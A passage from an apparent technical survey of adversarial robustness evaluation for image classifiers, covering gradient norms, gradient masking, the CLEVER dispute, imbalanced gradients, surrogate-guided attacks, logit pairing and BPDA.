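The guaranteed distance can't exceed R because the gradient could be larger outside the region. A larger R raises this cap but may also raise L_j(R), so the method uses the R that gives the largest guaranteed distance. At the saddle in the two-pixel example, the largest L1 norm of the gradient within distance R is 10R, and the best choice of R guarantees a distance of 0.173, equal to R itself. This is less than the true distance of 0.245, but it is a valid lower bound, unlike the infinite estimate from the gradient at the saddle alone.

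L_j(R) is a local Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast a function can change within a region. A global constant covers all inputs and gives a much weaker guarantee. Hein and Andriushchenko explain that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between them, and a global constant would reflect only the transitions. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

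The largest gradient is hard to compute. For L2 perturbations, Hein and Andriushchenko derived limits on it for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer. They report that the computation grows rapidly as layers are added.

### Why the cross-entropy gradient is not comparable across models

Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies both the margin and its gradient by ten, so the estimated distance stays the same. The cross-entropy gradient, however, can shrink almost to zero, as shown earlier. The table shows model A at three scales and a model B that is five times as hard to attack.

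| Model | Margin | L1 norm of margin gradient | Estimated L-infinity distance | L1 norm of cross-entropy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | 6.0 |
| A, logits × 10 | 20 | 500 | 0.04 | 0.000001 |
| A, logits × 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.04 | 2.3 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Ranking the models by cross-entropy gradient would correctly put B ahead of the original A, but would wrongly put the rescaled A far ahead of B. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) rescaled the logits of an adversarially trained model by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 and found that even its measured accuracy under PGD changed markedly.

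For two classes, dividing the norm of the cross-entropy gradient by the wrong class's probability gives the norm of the margin gradient, which here is 5.96 / 0.119 = 50. With more classes, or when rounding has made the cross-entropy gradient inaccurate, it is better to differentiate the margin directly.

Within a single model, the size of the cross-entropy gradient can still help show which inputs are harder to attack. In a linear two-class model, the margin gradient is the same at every input, so a smaller cross-entropy gradient always means a larger margin and a more distant boundary. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses a related pattern in a proof about logistic models, in which easy examples have smaller gradient norms than hard ones under both standard and adversarial training. In deep networks, a smaller cross-entropy gradient doesn't guarantee a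 more distant boundary, because the margin gradient varies from input to input.

### Gradient norms measured in trained networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the link between gradient size and vulnerability on CIFAR-10 networks that had the same architecture but were trained either with gradient penalties or on FGSM or PGD examples, at various strengths. The average norm of the loss gradient almost determined how vulnerable a network was, whatever the training method.

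Two features of this test favoured a close match. The L-infinity bound was 0.005 of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 0.031, and the linear approximation is most accurate for small perturbations. The models also shared an architecture, which probably kept their logits on similar scales.

To test the √d growth described earlier, the same study enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels. The L1 norm of the gradient and the vulnerability grew as predicted while accuracy stayed about the same, but strong enough PGD training removed the growth. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also finds larger images easier to attack. On its Food-30 dataset, the mean squared perturbation of an average untargeted attack fell from 0.000315 at a resolution of 64 to 0.0000566 at 400. This means the typical change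 per pixel value shrank by a factor of 2.4, much less than the factor of 6.25 predicted by √d growth.

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured the L1 norm of the cross-entropy gradient on 10,000 unaltered ImageNet images, then split the images by whether ten-step PGD failed. The AutoAttack figures are for an L-infinity bound of 4/255.

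| Network and training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean norm where PGD failed | Mean norm on all other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.25% | 0% | 0.030 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 39.98% | 34.96% | 11.78 | 86.82 |
| Swin-B, standard | 2.77% | 0% | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B, adversarial | 59.25% | 56.16% | 10.96 | 75.90 |
| Swin-L, standard | 2.07% | 0% | 285.9 | 2,453 |
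| Swin-L, adversarial | 61.33% | 59.56% | 7.08 | 75.64 |

Over all images, the adversarially trained networks had mean gradient norms 53 to 104 times smaller than those of the standard networks with the same architecture. Within every network, the norm was also smaller for images on which PGD failed. Part of this second difference is automatic, because the last column includes images that the model misclassified before any attack. The model gives their true class a low probability, which tends to make the cross-entropy gradient large. These images make up about 60% of that column for the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

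For the adversarially trained networks, a small gradient usually meant that an image was hard to attack. AutoAttack fooled these networks on only about 3% to 13% of the images that had survived PGD. On the standard ResNet-50, PGD failed on 25 of the 10,000 images, but AutoAttack succeeded on all 25. Their mean gradient norm was 0.030, almost 400 times smaller than the mean for images that resisted PGD on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. These tiny gradients had stopped PGD, probably through saturation, but had not made the images harder to attack.

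*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) compared gradient norms on test and training images for about two dozen CIFAR-10 models. The table shows six of them, with their accuracy on test images under AutoAttack at an L-infinity bound of 8/255 and the mean L2 norm of the cross-entropy gradient. Jacobian regularisation penalises the derivatives of the logits during training.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean norm, test images | Mean norm, training images |
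|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.0680 | 0.0007 |
| Jacobian regularisation, strongest setting | 63.5% | 10.0% | 0.0246 | 0.0234 |
| FGSM training, ε = 8/255 | 67.0% | 26.0% | 0.0236 | 0.0039 |
| PGD training, ε = 8/255 | 66.0% | 27.5% | 0.0204 | 0.0049 |
| PGD training, ε = 16/255 | 53.5% | 33.0% | 0.0083 | 0.0057 |
| Adversarially trained model by Gowal and colleagues | 88.0% | 61.5% | 0.0085 | 0.0050 |

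The standard network has the largest gradient norm of the six on test images and the smallest on training images, but its robust accuracy against AutoAttack is zero on both. Saturation probably explains the small norm on training images, because standard training makes a network extremely confident on the images it has learned. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also saw gradient norms fall on training images and rise on test images as training continued.

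This probably explains a result in *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025), which measures how hard an image is to learn by its average input gradient norm. Adversarial training raised the average of this measure and left fewer images with low values. This fits the training column of Gomes's table, although it seems to contradict the finding that robust networks have smaller gradients.

Even on test images, models with nearly equal norms can differ greatly in robustness. The network with Jacobian regularisation and the one trained on FGSM examples have norms of 0.0246 and 0.0236, but robust accuracies of 10% and 26%. Gomes also measured the relative error of a linear approximation to the logit of the predicted class. At a bound of 8/255, it was 0.49 for the Jacobian-regularised network and 0.30 for the FGSM-trained one, so greater curvature may account for part of the gap. The last two models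 in the table also have almost the same norm, but one has nearly twice the robust accuracy. Their clean accuracies of 53.5% and 88.0% suggest that the weaker one has smaller or negative margins on many images.

Gomes's report is a draft, and its accuracies come in steps of 0.5 percentage points, which suggests that each test used about 200 images. That is enough to tell 10% from 26%, but too few to tell 26% from 27.5%.

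### Training with a penalty on the gradient

If small gradients make a model robust, training should be able to improve robustness by penalising large ones. Drucker and LeCun introduced such a penalty in the early 1990s as "double backpropagation", to help networks generalise to new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to cross-entropy as a defence. For each training example, their network minimises

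loss + λ‖∇loss‖₂²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that a closely related penalty matches a simple form of adversarial training to first order. Training on equal shares of clean and FGSM-altered images is approximately the same as adding ε/2 times the L1 norm of the gradient to the loss. In their CIFAR-10 tests, gradient penalties and PGD training gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability, though only at the small bound of 0.5%.

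A network could satisfy such a penalty without becoming more robust, just by increasing its logits as in the rescaling example. Another option is to penalise the gradient of the network's outputs. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) reports an estimated Lipschitz constant of 1.32 for a penalised CIFAR-10 model and 13.70 for an undefended one. But as Finlay and Oberman point out, a smaller gradient does not improve robustness if the margin shrinks with it. They therefore attacked their own penalised networks with methods that use no gradients, and found no sign of gradient masking.

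Finlay and Oberman also made the penalty cheaper. The direct method has to differentiate the gradient itself with respect to the weights. They instead estimate the squared L2 norm from two values of the loss:

‖∇loss(x)‖₂² ≈ ((loss(x + hd) − loss(x)) / h)²

where d is the gradient scaled to length one and h is a small step. They trained ImageNet networks this way in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

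The best results come from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. They trained a Swin-B transformer with an L1 penalty and compared it with adversarial training that used three PGD steps. Accuracy under AutoAttack was:

| Training | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

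The penalised network was never trained on attacked images, and each training batch took about 63% as long as in adversarial training. Since AutoAttack doesn't depend on gradients alone, gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for the network's 51.58% accuracy. This is strong evidence that smaller gradients can cause robustness rather than merely accompany it. The penalised network falls further behind the adversarially trained one as the perturbation bound grows, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 at 4/255, as one would expect if the penalty controls the slope at the image better than the curvature around it.

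How much robustness a gradient penalty adds depends strongly on the network's activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with smooth activations and trained both versions with the same gradient penalty. The smooth version became about as robust as an adversarially trained one, while the ReLU version lost much of its clean accuracy and gained little robustness. They suggest that this explains why earlier work found gradient penalties disappointing on large datasets.

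### The CLEVER dispute

Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee needs the largest gradient in a region, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed estimating it by sampling. Their CLEVER score for an image and a chosen wrong class works as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within distance R of the image, and compute the dual norm of the gradient of the difference between the two logits at each one.
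2. Keep the largest norm, and repeat for 500 batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which describes maxima that have an upper limit, to the 500 results. The fitted limit is the estimate of the largest gradient.
4. Divide the logit difference at the image by this limit. The score is the result or R, whichever is smaller.

Computing the score takes 512,000 gradients for each image and target class. The score doesn't depend on any particular attack, and Weng and colleagues present it as an estimated lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

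Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER's estimate of a bound is not itself a bound. In his counterexample, a staircase function rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels before it reaches an ordinary network. The rounding barely changes the network's behaviour but makes the input gradient zero at almost every point. CLEVER therefore samples only zeros and gives the network a high robustness score.

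A staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the theory behind CLEVER doesn't strictly apply to it. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which random samples miss if the ramps are narrow enough. With 512,000 samples of 3,072 pixel values each, a ramp would need to take up less than about a billionth of each step to be missed, but ordinary rounding in a computer is just as abrupt. Goodfellow adds that saturated units inside a network can also produce zero gradients, and that CLEVER does not detect this.

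In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng and colleagues reply that CLEVER avoids softmax saturation by using logits, and that its random samples are likely to escape small flat regions. For a known rounding step, they compute the gradient as if the step returned its input unchanged. They tested this on 100 ImageNet images with a DenseNet, once after reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 and once after JPEG compression. The average CLEVER scores fell by 19% to 28%, so neither step made the network look more robust.

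The claim that the concerns "can be safely eliminated" is too strong. The reply resolves the staircase example only if the evaluator knows about the rounding and can replace its derivative. It doesn't cover masking that arises unnoticed during training. Using logits avoids a saturated softmax, but not saturated units in earlier layers.

The results in the original CLEVER paper also support Goodfellow's main point. A lower bound can never exceed the size of a successful adversarial perturbation, but on the Inception-v3 network the L2 score exceeded it for up to 25% of images. On an MNIST network with bounded ReLU units, which have zero gradient above a fixed limit, even the average score was too high. It was 3.31 for the least likely target class, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average perturbation of 2.35. For the easiest target class on a small CIFAR-10 network, the figures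 were 0.60 and 0.26.

The sampling method may be part of the problem, because the samples can easily miss a steep region near the image. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to its surface. Weng and colleagues used a radius of 5, so almost every L2 sample is about 5 from the image, while many of the adversarial examples are less than 1 away.

CLEVER is still used as a heuristic. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes it as a metric, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) lists it as a way to estimate local Lipschitz constants. It can help compare similar networks whose gradients are known to be reliable, since its average scores mostly rose and fell with the size of the perturbations that attacks needed. It can't certify an unfamiliar defence, because masked gradients can both raise the score and make PGD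 fail.

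## When is the gradient large enough but pointing the wrong way?

PGD can follow a gradient of ordinary size to an input that the classifier still labels correctly, even though an adversarial example lies within the bound in another direction. Counting zero gradients or recording the gradient norm does not reveal this kind of gradient masking.

### When one logit outweighs the other

The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of the gradient of z_max, the largest logit among the wrong classes, and the gradient of −z_y, where z_y is the logit of the true class. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) call the gradient imbalanced when one of these terms outweighs the other and pushes the attack in a poor direction.

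Their illustration has one input value x and two classes. The true class is 1, the input starts at 0, and the bound lets it move anywhere between −2 and 2. They draw the logits as curves. These formulas give curves that behave the same way:

z_1 = 4 − x if x is at least −0.5, and 5.5 + 2x otherwise

z_2 = 2 − 0.5x

At 0 the logits are 4 and 2. Moving right lowers z_1 twice as fast as z_2, so the margin loss rises at a rate of 0.5 and PGD moves right until it reaches 2, where the logits are 2 and 1 and the classifier is still correct. Moving left raises z_1 at first, so PGD doesn't go that way, but z_1 falls steeply once the input is below −0.5. At −2 the logits are 1.5 and 3, and the classifier is wrong.

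The size of the gradient is 0.5 throughout the failed run, so it can't be used to detect the failure. The convergence measure c is 0 at the end point, as expected at a maximum within the bound. Cross-entropy would also fail, because with two classes its gradient has the same sign as the margin loss gradient. An attack that maximised z_2 alone would go left from the start and succeed.

Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in a network trained by adversarial interpolation, a method that alters both images and labels. For one test image, the margin loss stayed flat in the direction that lowers the true class's logit and rose sharply in the opposite direction. To fool the network, the attack first had to raise the true class's logit, which it was meant to lower.

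### The gradient imbalance ratio

An image has thousands of input values, and the two parts of the gradient can conflict at some and agree at others. The gradient imbalance ratio (GIR) uses only the pixel values at which the two parts have opposite signs. Let r_1 be the L1 norm of the margin-loss gradient over those where the z_max part is larger, and r_2 the same norm over those where the −z_y part is larger. Then

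GIR = max(r_1 / r_2, r_2 / r_1)

Suppose an image has three pixel values, the gradient of z_max is (−1, 2, 1) and the gradient of −z_y is (4, −1, 2). Their sum is (3, 1, 3). The two parts have the same sign at the third value, so it is not counted. The −z_y part is larger at the first value, so r_2 is 3. The z_max part is larger at the second, so r_1 is 1, and the ratio is 3. Unlike the gradient norm, the ratio would not change if all the logits doubled.

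Ma and colleagues warn that the ratio alone cannot predict how far an attack overestimates robustness. In their test, a model trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training, has a higher ratio than two other models but is about 12 percentage points more robust than one and 34 points more robust than the other. The researchers explain that the ratio describes the gradient only at the current point and can fall as the attack proceeds.

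### The margin decomposition attack

Their attack maximises the two parts separately before combining them. In a run of 100 steps, the first 20 maximise either z_max or −z_y, alternating from one restart to the next. The other 80 steps start from the resulting point and maximise the full margin loss. Both stages use the same step-size schedule as PMA, starting at 2ε.

They compared this attack with four other untargeted attacks on 17 CIFAR-10 models, at an L-infinity bound of 8/255. On six models it lowered robust accuracy by more than 2 points below the best of the four, and by up to 6.4 points. The table shows these six, with an ordinary adversarially trained model in the last row:

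| Training method | PGD | APGD with DLR | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 52.87% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 51.82% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% | 46.36% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible | 60.61% | 50.54% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| MMA | 47.96% | 46.39% | 43.82% | 41.51% |
| JARN-AT1 | 19.36% | 20.57% | 17.32% | 16.55% |
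| Standard adversarial | 45.32% | 51.22% | 44.70% | 44.45% |

Under PGD, the adversarial interpolation model looks like the most robust of all 17. Under AutoAttack it is the third least robust.

The comparison with PGD changes both the loss and the step size, because PGD took steps of 0.8/255 and margin decomposition started with steps of 16/255. Ma and colleagues report that large first steps help, but they also ran 20-step PGD with the step size fixed at ε/4 and changed only the loss. Maximising z_max alone fooled more images than maximising the full margin loss on the first four models in the table, but fewer on the standard model. The direction of the gradient is therefore part of the problem whatever the step size.

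The order of the stages matters less. On the adversarial interpolation model, the attack succeeded on 45.18% of test images in the normal order, 43.17% in reverse order and 44.53% without the second stage, compared with 17.2% for PGD.

An evaluator who already runs AutoAttack gains little from margin decomposition. Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with versions of it, and the resulting ensemble lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. The risk of overestimating robustness is greatest for evaluations that rely on PGD.

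More steps and restarts improve PGD only slightly. On the adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and sensible models, running 400 steps from each of 100 starts lowered robust accuracy by 2 to 5 points compared with an ordinary 40-step run. Adding momentum made the attack worse.

Comparing PGD with SPSA, a gradient-free attack, also failed to reveal the masking, because SPSA succeeded less often than PGD on all four of the most imbalanced models. SPSA also searches for inputs that increase a loss, so a misleading loss sends it in the wrong direction too. When Ma and colleagues ran SPSA with the losses from margin decomposition, its success rate on the feature scattering model rose from 28.2% to 45.6%.

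### Label smoothing

Adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and bilateral training all use label smoothing, which Ma and colleagues suspect is a common cause of imbalance. Ordinary training sets the target probability of the true class to 1, while label smoothing with factor s sets it to 1 − s and divides the remaining s evenly among the wrong classes.

With ten classes and s = 0.5, the target is 0.5 for the true class and about 0.056 for each of the others. A network that meets these targets exactly has nine equal wrong logits and a logit margin of log 9, about 2.2. Its softmax is far from saturated, so the rounding errors described earlier can't explain why an attack fails. Ma and colleagues argue that pushing the wrong logits towards a common value shrinks their gradients, so the gradient of −z_y dominates.

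They trained the same type of network with and without smoothing at s = 0.5 and measured robust accuracy:

| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, smoothed labels | 10.86% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, smoothed labels | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Smoothing made both networks look more robust under PGD without making either harder to attack. The explanations for the other three imbalanced models are more speculative. MMA and sensible training, for example, stop altering a training image once the network misclassifies it or its loss reaches a threshold. Ma and colleagues think that this also evens out the network's outputs for the wrong classes.

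*Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) deliberately produced a much larger effect. Its training method, Mask-AT, adds random noise of up to several times ε to each image, takes one FGSM step, clips the result to the ε bound and trains on it with smoothed labels. For a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 with noise of up to 6ε, 20-step PGD reduced accuracy to zero without label smoothing and to about 75% with smoothing of s = 0.75.

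Training with ten attack steps instead of one removed most of the effect. Label smoothing therefore seems most misleading when the training attack is weak, although a stronger training attack does not always prevent the problem (see the 51.15% in the table above).

Naseer and colleagues also sketch a proof that smoothing weakens the derivatives of the training loss with respect to the logits. Training uses those derivatives to update the weights. The proof does not establish which way the trained network's input gradient points, so the experiments are better evidence.

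### Taking directions from a surrogate model

To get around the masking, Naseer and colleagues use a guided attack that computes its gradient through both the target model and a surrogate, a second classifier whose gradients are reliable. Attacking the surrogate alone and transferring the result works less well, because the perturbation then fits details of the surrogate that the target model does not share.

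Let f be the logits of the target model, h those of the surrogate, x the original image and x′ the altered one. The attack maximises the sum of two terms:

- the cross-entropy of f(x′) after multiplying it, class by class, by h(x′) and dividing by the L2 norm of f(x′)
- log(A / (A + B)), where A is the exponential of the cosine similarity between f(x′) and h(x′), and B is the exponential of the cosine similarity between f(x′) and f(x)

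The first term rescales the target's logits. The second favors images on which the target's logits are closer to the surrogate's and further from their values on the original image. The attack takes ordinary sign steps from the original image, without restarts.

The table compares 50 steps of this attack with 100 steps of PGD at an L-infinity bound of 8/255. All five training methods used label smoothing here. AvMix stands for adversarial vertex mixup, which blends both images and labels.

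| Training method | CIFAR-10: PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | Guided | CIFAR-100: PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 46.8% | 45.8% | 44.7% | 25.6% | 23.6% | 23.4% |
| TRADES | 53.1% | 52.0% | 51.9% | 28.3% | 25.7% | 25.4% |
| Feature scattering | 68.6% | 60.6% | 40.9% | 42.0% | 24.6% | 1.1% |
| AvMix | 70.4% | 59.7% | 46.4% | 43.2% | 27.4% | 1.9% |
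| Mask-AT | 72.9% | 64.6% | 29.7% | 39.5% | 25.2% | 1.6% |

Guidance makes little difference for the first two methods but a large difference for the other three. On CIFAR-100, switching to the margin loss removes part of the overestimate, and guidance removes almost all of the rest.

Naseer and colleagues say that the attack matches AutoAttack with much less computation, but whether it does depends on the set-up. It reduced the CIFAR-10 feature scattering model's accuracy to 40.9% in this comparison and to 36.0% in another test with a ResNet-18 as the surrogate. AutoAttack reduced it to 36.65% in the test by Ma and colleagues. The attack also needs a surrogate for the same task with gradients known to be reliable. Naseer and colleagues found that an ordinary undefended network works but needs more steps.

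They also found that, over 20 steps against the Mask-AT network, the average L1 size of the gradient was larger for the guided attack than for PGD with either loss. They conclude that guidance supplies stronger gradients, but the comparison is hard to interpret because each attack differentiates a different loss. The guided loss multiplies the logits by those of another network and includes that network's gradient, so its gradient could be larger without pointing in a better direction.

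### Bumpy loss surfaces

A gradient can also mislead because it changes direction over very short distances. Suppose the loss depends on one input value x as

loss = x + 0.05 sin(100x)

The loss rises steadily overall, with small ripples about 0.063 apart. Its derivative, 1 + 5 cos(100x), varies between −4 and 6. The ripples raise the derivative's average size from 1 to about 3.2 but make the gradient less useful.

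An attack that starts at 0 with steps of 0.005 gets stuck near the top of the first ripple, at about 0.018, where the loss is 0.07. A bound of 0.5 allows a loss of about 0.5. Steps of 0.063 would reach that loss, because each would land at almost the same point on the next ripple, where the derivative is positive again.

Logit pairing is the best-documented defence with such a surface. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) added a term to adversarial training that penalises differences between the logits of an image and those of its attacked version. They reported that this raised accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed clean logit pairing, which penalises differences between the logits of unaltered images and avoids the computation needed to run attacks during training.

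Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the released ImageNet model at the original L-infinity bound of 16/255. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, their targeted attack made the model predict the chosen class for 98.6% of images and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said their published figures came from other, unreleased models.

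Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around several test images and found that adversarial logit pairing sometimes lowered the loss near the image and made it bumpier. PGD needed more steps to converge than it did on an undefended network, but it still succeeded. The plots don't include the gradient norm, so we can't tell from them whether the gradient was unusually small.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, varied the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts. They also tested logit squeezing, a related method that penalises large logits. The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images at an L-infinity bound of 0.3:

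| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01, 1 start | 200 steps of 0.196, 1 start | 200 steps of 0.196, 10,000 starts | SPSA, 1 start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 44.8% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 54.1% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 92.9% |

For logit squeezing, more and larger steps lowered accuracy by about 32 points, and the extra starts lowered it by another 34. The same changes lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy by only 2.5 and 4.7 points. As in the earlier MNIST test, part of the first drop may be because 40 steps of 0.01 can move an input only a limited distance.

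The restarts mattered because success depended heavily on the starting point. For some images, only a few of 10,000 runs against the clean logit pairing model reached a cross-entropy of 2.3. Above that value the true class has a probability below 0.1, so with ten classes another class must have a higher probability. Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, saw tightly concentrated final losses on their own models. Using so many restarts takes a lot of computation, since 10,000 runs of 200 steps require two million gradients per image.

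The results for adversarial logit pairing depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 at a bound of 16/255, a model trained with it kept 10.7% accuracy against the strongest attack, compared with 6.7% to 7.3% for adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, targeted attacks reduced the accuracy of a model released by Kannan and colleagues to 31.8% with ten steps, 10.0% with 400 larger steps, and 3.6% with 100 restarts. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gains on the smaller datasets are real or come from a distorted loss surface that even their strongest attack could not fully search.

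### A front end that barely changes the image

Networks can also mask gradients without label smoothing or a penalty on the logits. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. This front end is fully convolutional and differentiable, with a skip connection that carries the input directly to the output and usually helps gradients pass through. They froze the classifier and trained the front end on PGD examples for at most one epoch, at a very low learning rate of about 10^−6.

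The front end returned almost the same image it received, and accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. Without it, PGD reduced the accuracy of these classifiers to between 0% and 1%. With it, 50-step PGD with five restarts had little effect:

| Dataset and classifier | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | Modified backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
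| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97% | 96% | 85% | 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 68% | 65% | 48% | 2% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70% | 68% | 28% | 2% | 0% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 82% | 79% | 48% | 21% | 0% |

The last column gives results for a PGD attack that ignores the front end and uses the classifier's own gradient. The attack needed only ten steps and five restarts. The test sets were small (500 CIFAR images or 200 ImageNet images), but the gaps are too large for sampling error to explain.

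A gradient-free attack did expose the masking here, so the full AutoAttack would have given the right result for most of these single models. Boytsov and colleagues removed that safeguard by combining three such models and picking one at random for each query. For vision transformers on CIFAR-10, the combination kept 74% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack meant for randomized models, but 1% under the attack with the modified backward pass. With adversarially trained classifiers, the combination kept 90.8% under AutoAttack, but only 18.2% against adversarial examples built on the classifiers without their front ends.

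Boytsov and colleagues also recorded the sizes of the gradients, to rule out numerical errors. They ran 50-step PGD on 500 images against a ResNet-152, with and without the front end. No gradient entry was infinite or undefined in either case, and only 10% to 30% of entries were smaller than 0.01. With the front end, the most extreme entries were 10 to 100 times larger. Someone who checked only the gradient norm would have seen no problem, and might have taken the larger entries as a sign that the gradient was useful to the attack.

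They trace the masking to the front end but don't explain how it arises. The ripple example suggests one possible explanation. Write the front end's output as x + r(x), where r(x) is the small change it makes, and let g be the classifier's own gradient. By the chain rule, the whole model's input gradient is g plus g multiplied by the derivatives of r. A small r can have large derivatives. A ripple of height 0.001 that repeats every 0.001 has slopes of up to 6.3. The second term could then outweigh g and send the attack in the wrong direction. The modified backward pass drops that term and keeps g. The larger extreme entries fit this explanation, but confirming it would require measuring the two terms separately.

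## What can an attack follow when the derivative is missing or random?

The attack that exposed the denoising front end left out a derivative that existed but was misleading. Some models instead contain operations with no useful derivative, such as rounding, and others respond differently each time to the same input. PGD can still attack the first kind if the attacker substitutes another derivative, and the second if the attacker averages the gradient over the randomness.

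### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from the design of a defence rather than from what a network happened to learn. They distinguish three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the model contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from run to run, because the network or a transformation of its input is random.
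- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** become too small or too large to use after passing through a very long computation, such as a defence that runs another network many times before the classifier.

They re-tested nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference whose authors claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation bounds of the original papers. For four of the seven, the figures before and after were:

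| Defence | Kind of obfuscation | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations such as JPEG compression | Shattered, some also random | Over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
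| PixelDefend | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training without thermometer encoding kept 47% accuracy, so the encoding made that network weaker. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their robustness below the claimed level.

### A substitute derivative for the backward pass

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with an operation that has no useful derivative. Each step of the attack runs as follows:

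1. Run the complete model forward with the real operation in place, and record the loss and the answer.
2. Go backward through the network, using the exact derivative of every other layer.
3. At the problem operation, use the derivative of a smooth function that approximates it.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step with the resulting gradient.

If the operation returns almost the same image it receives, the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. This special case is the straight-through estimator.

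Suppose a classifier rounds a pixel value x to the nearest multiple of 0.1, q, and its logit margin is 2.65 − 5q. At x = 0.525, q is 0.5 and the margin is 0.15. The attack may change x by up to 0.05, in steps of 0.01. The derivative of the rounding is zero here, so plain PGD leaves x unchanged.

BPDA replaces that zero with 1, which gives a margin gradient of −5, so the attack raises x. After two steps x is 0.545, but q is still 0.5 and the margin hasn't changed. The third step takes x to 0.555, where q jumps to 0.6 and the margin falls to −0.35, so the classifier is now wrong.

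The forward pass has to use the real operation because the smooth version is a different model. Without rounding, the margin would be −0.025 after one step, and the attack would count as successful on an input that the real classifier still classifies correctly. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth substitute in both the forward and backward passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

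Thermometer encoding needs a less obvious substitute for its derivative. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump at each level with a ramp whose slope is 1 above the level and 0 below it. With this derivative, PGD reduced the accuracy of a network without adversarial training to 1% at half the usual bound. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each step follows a slightly inaccurate gradient.

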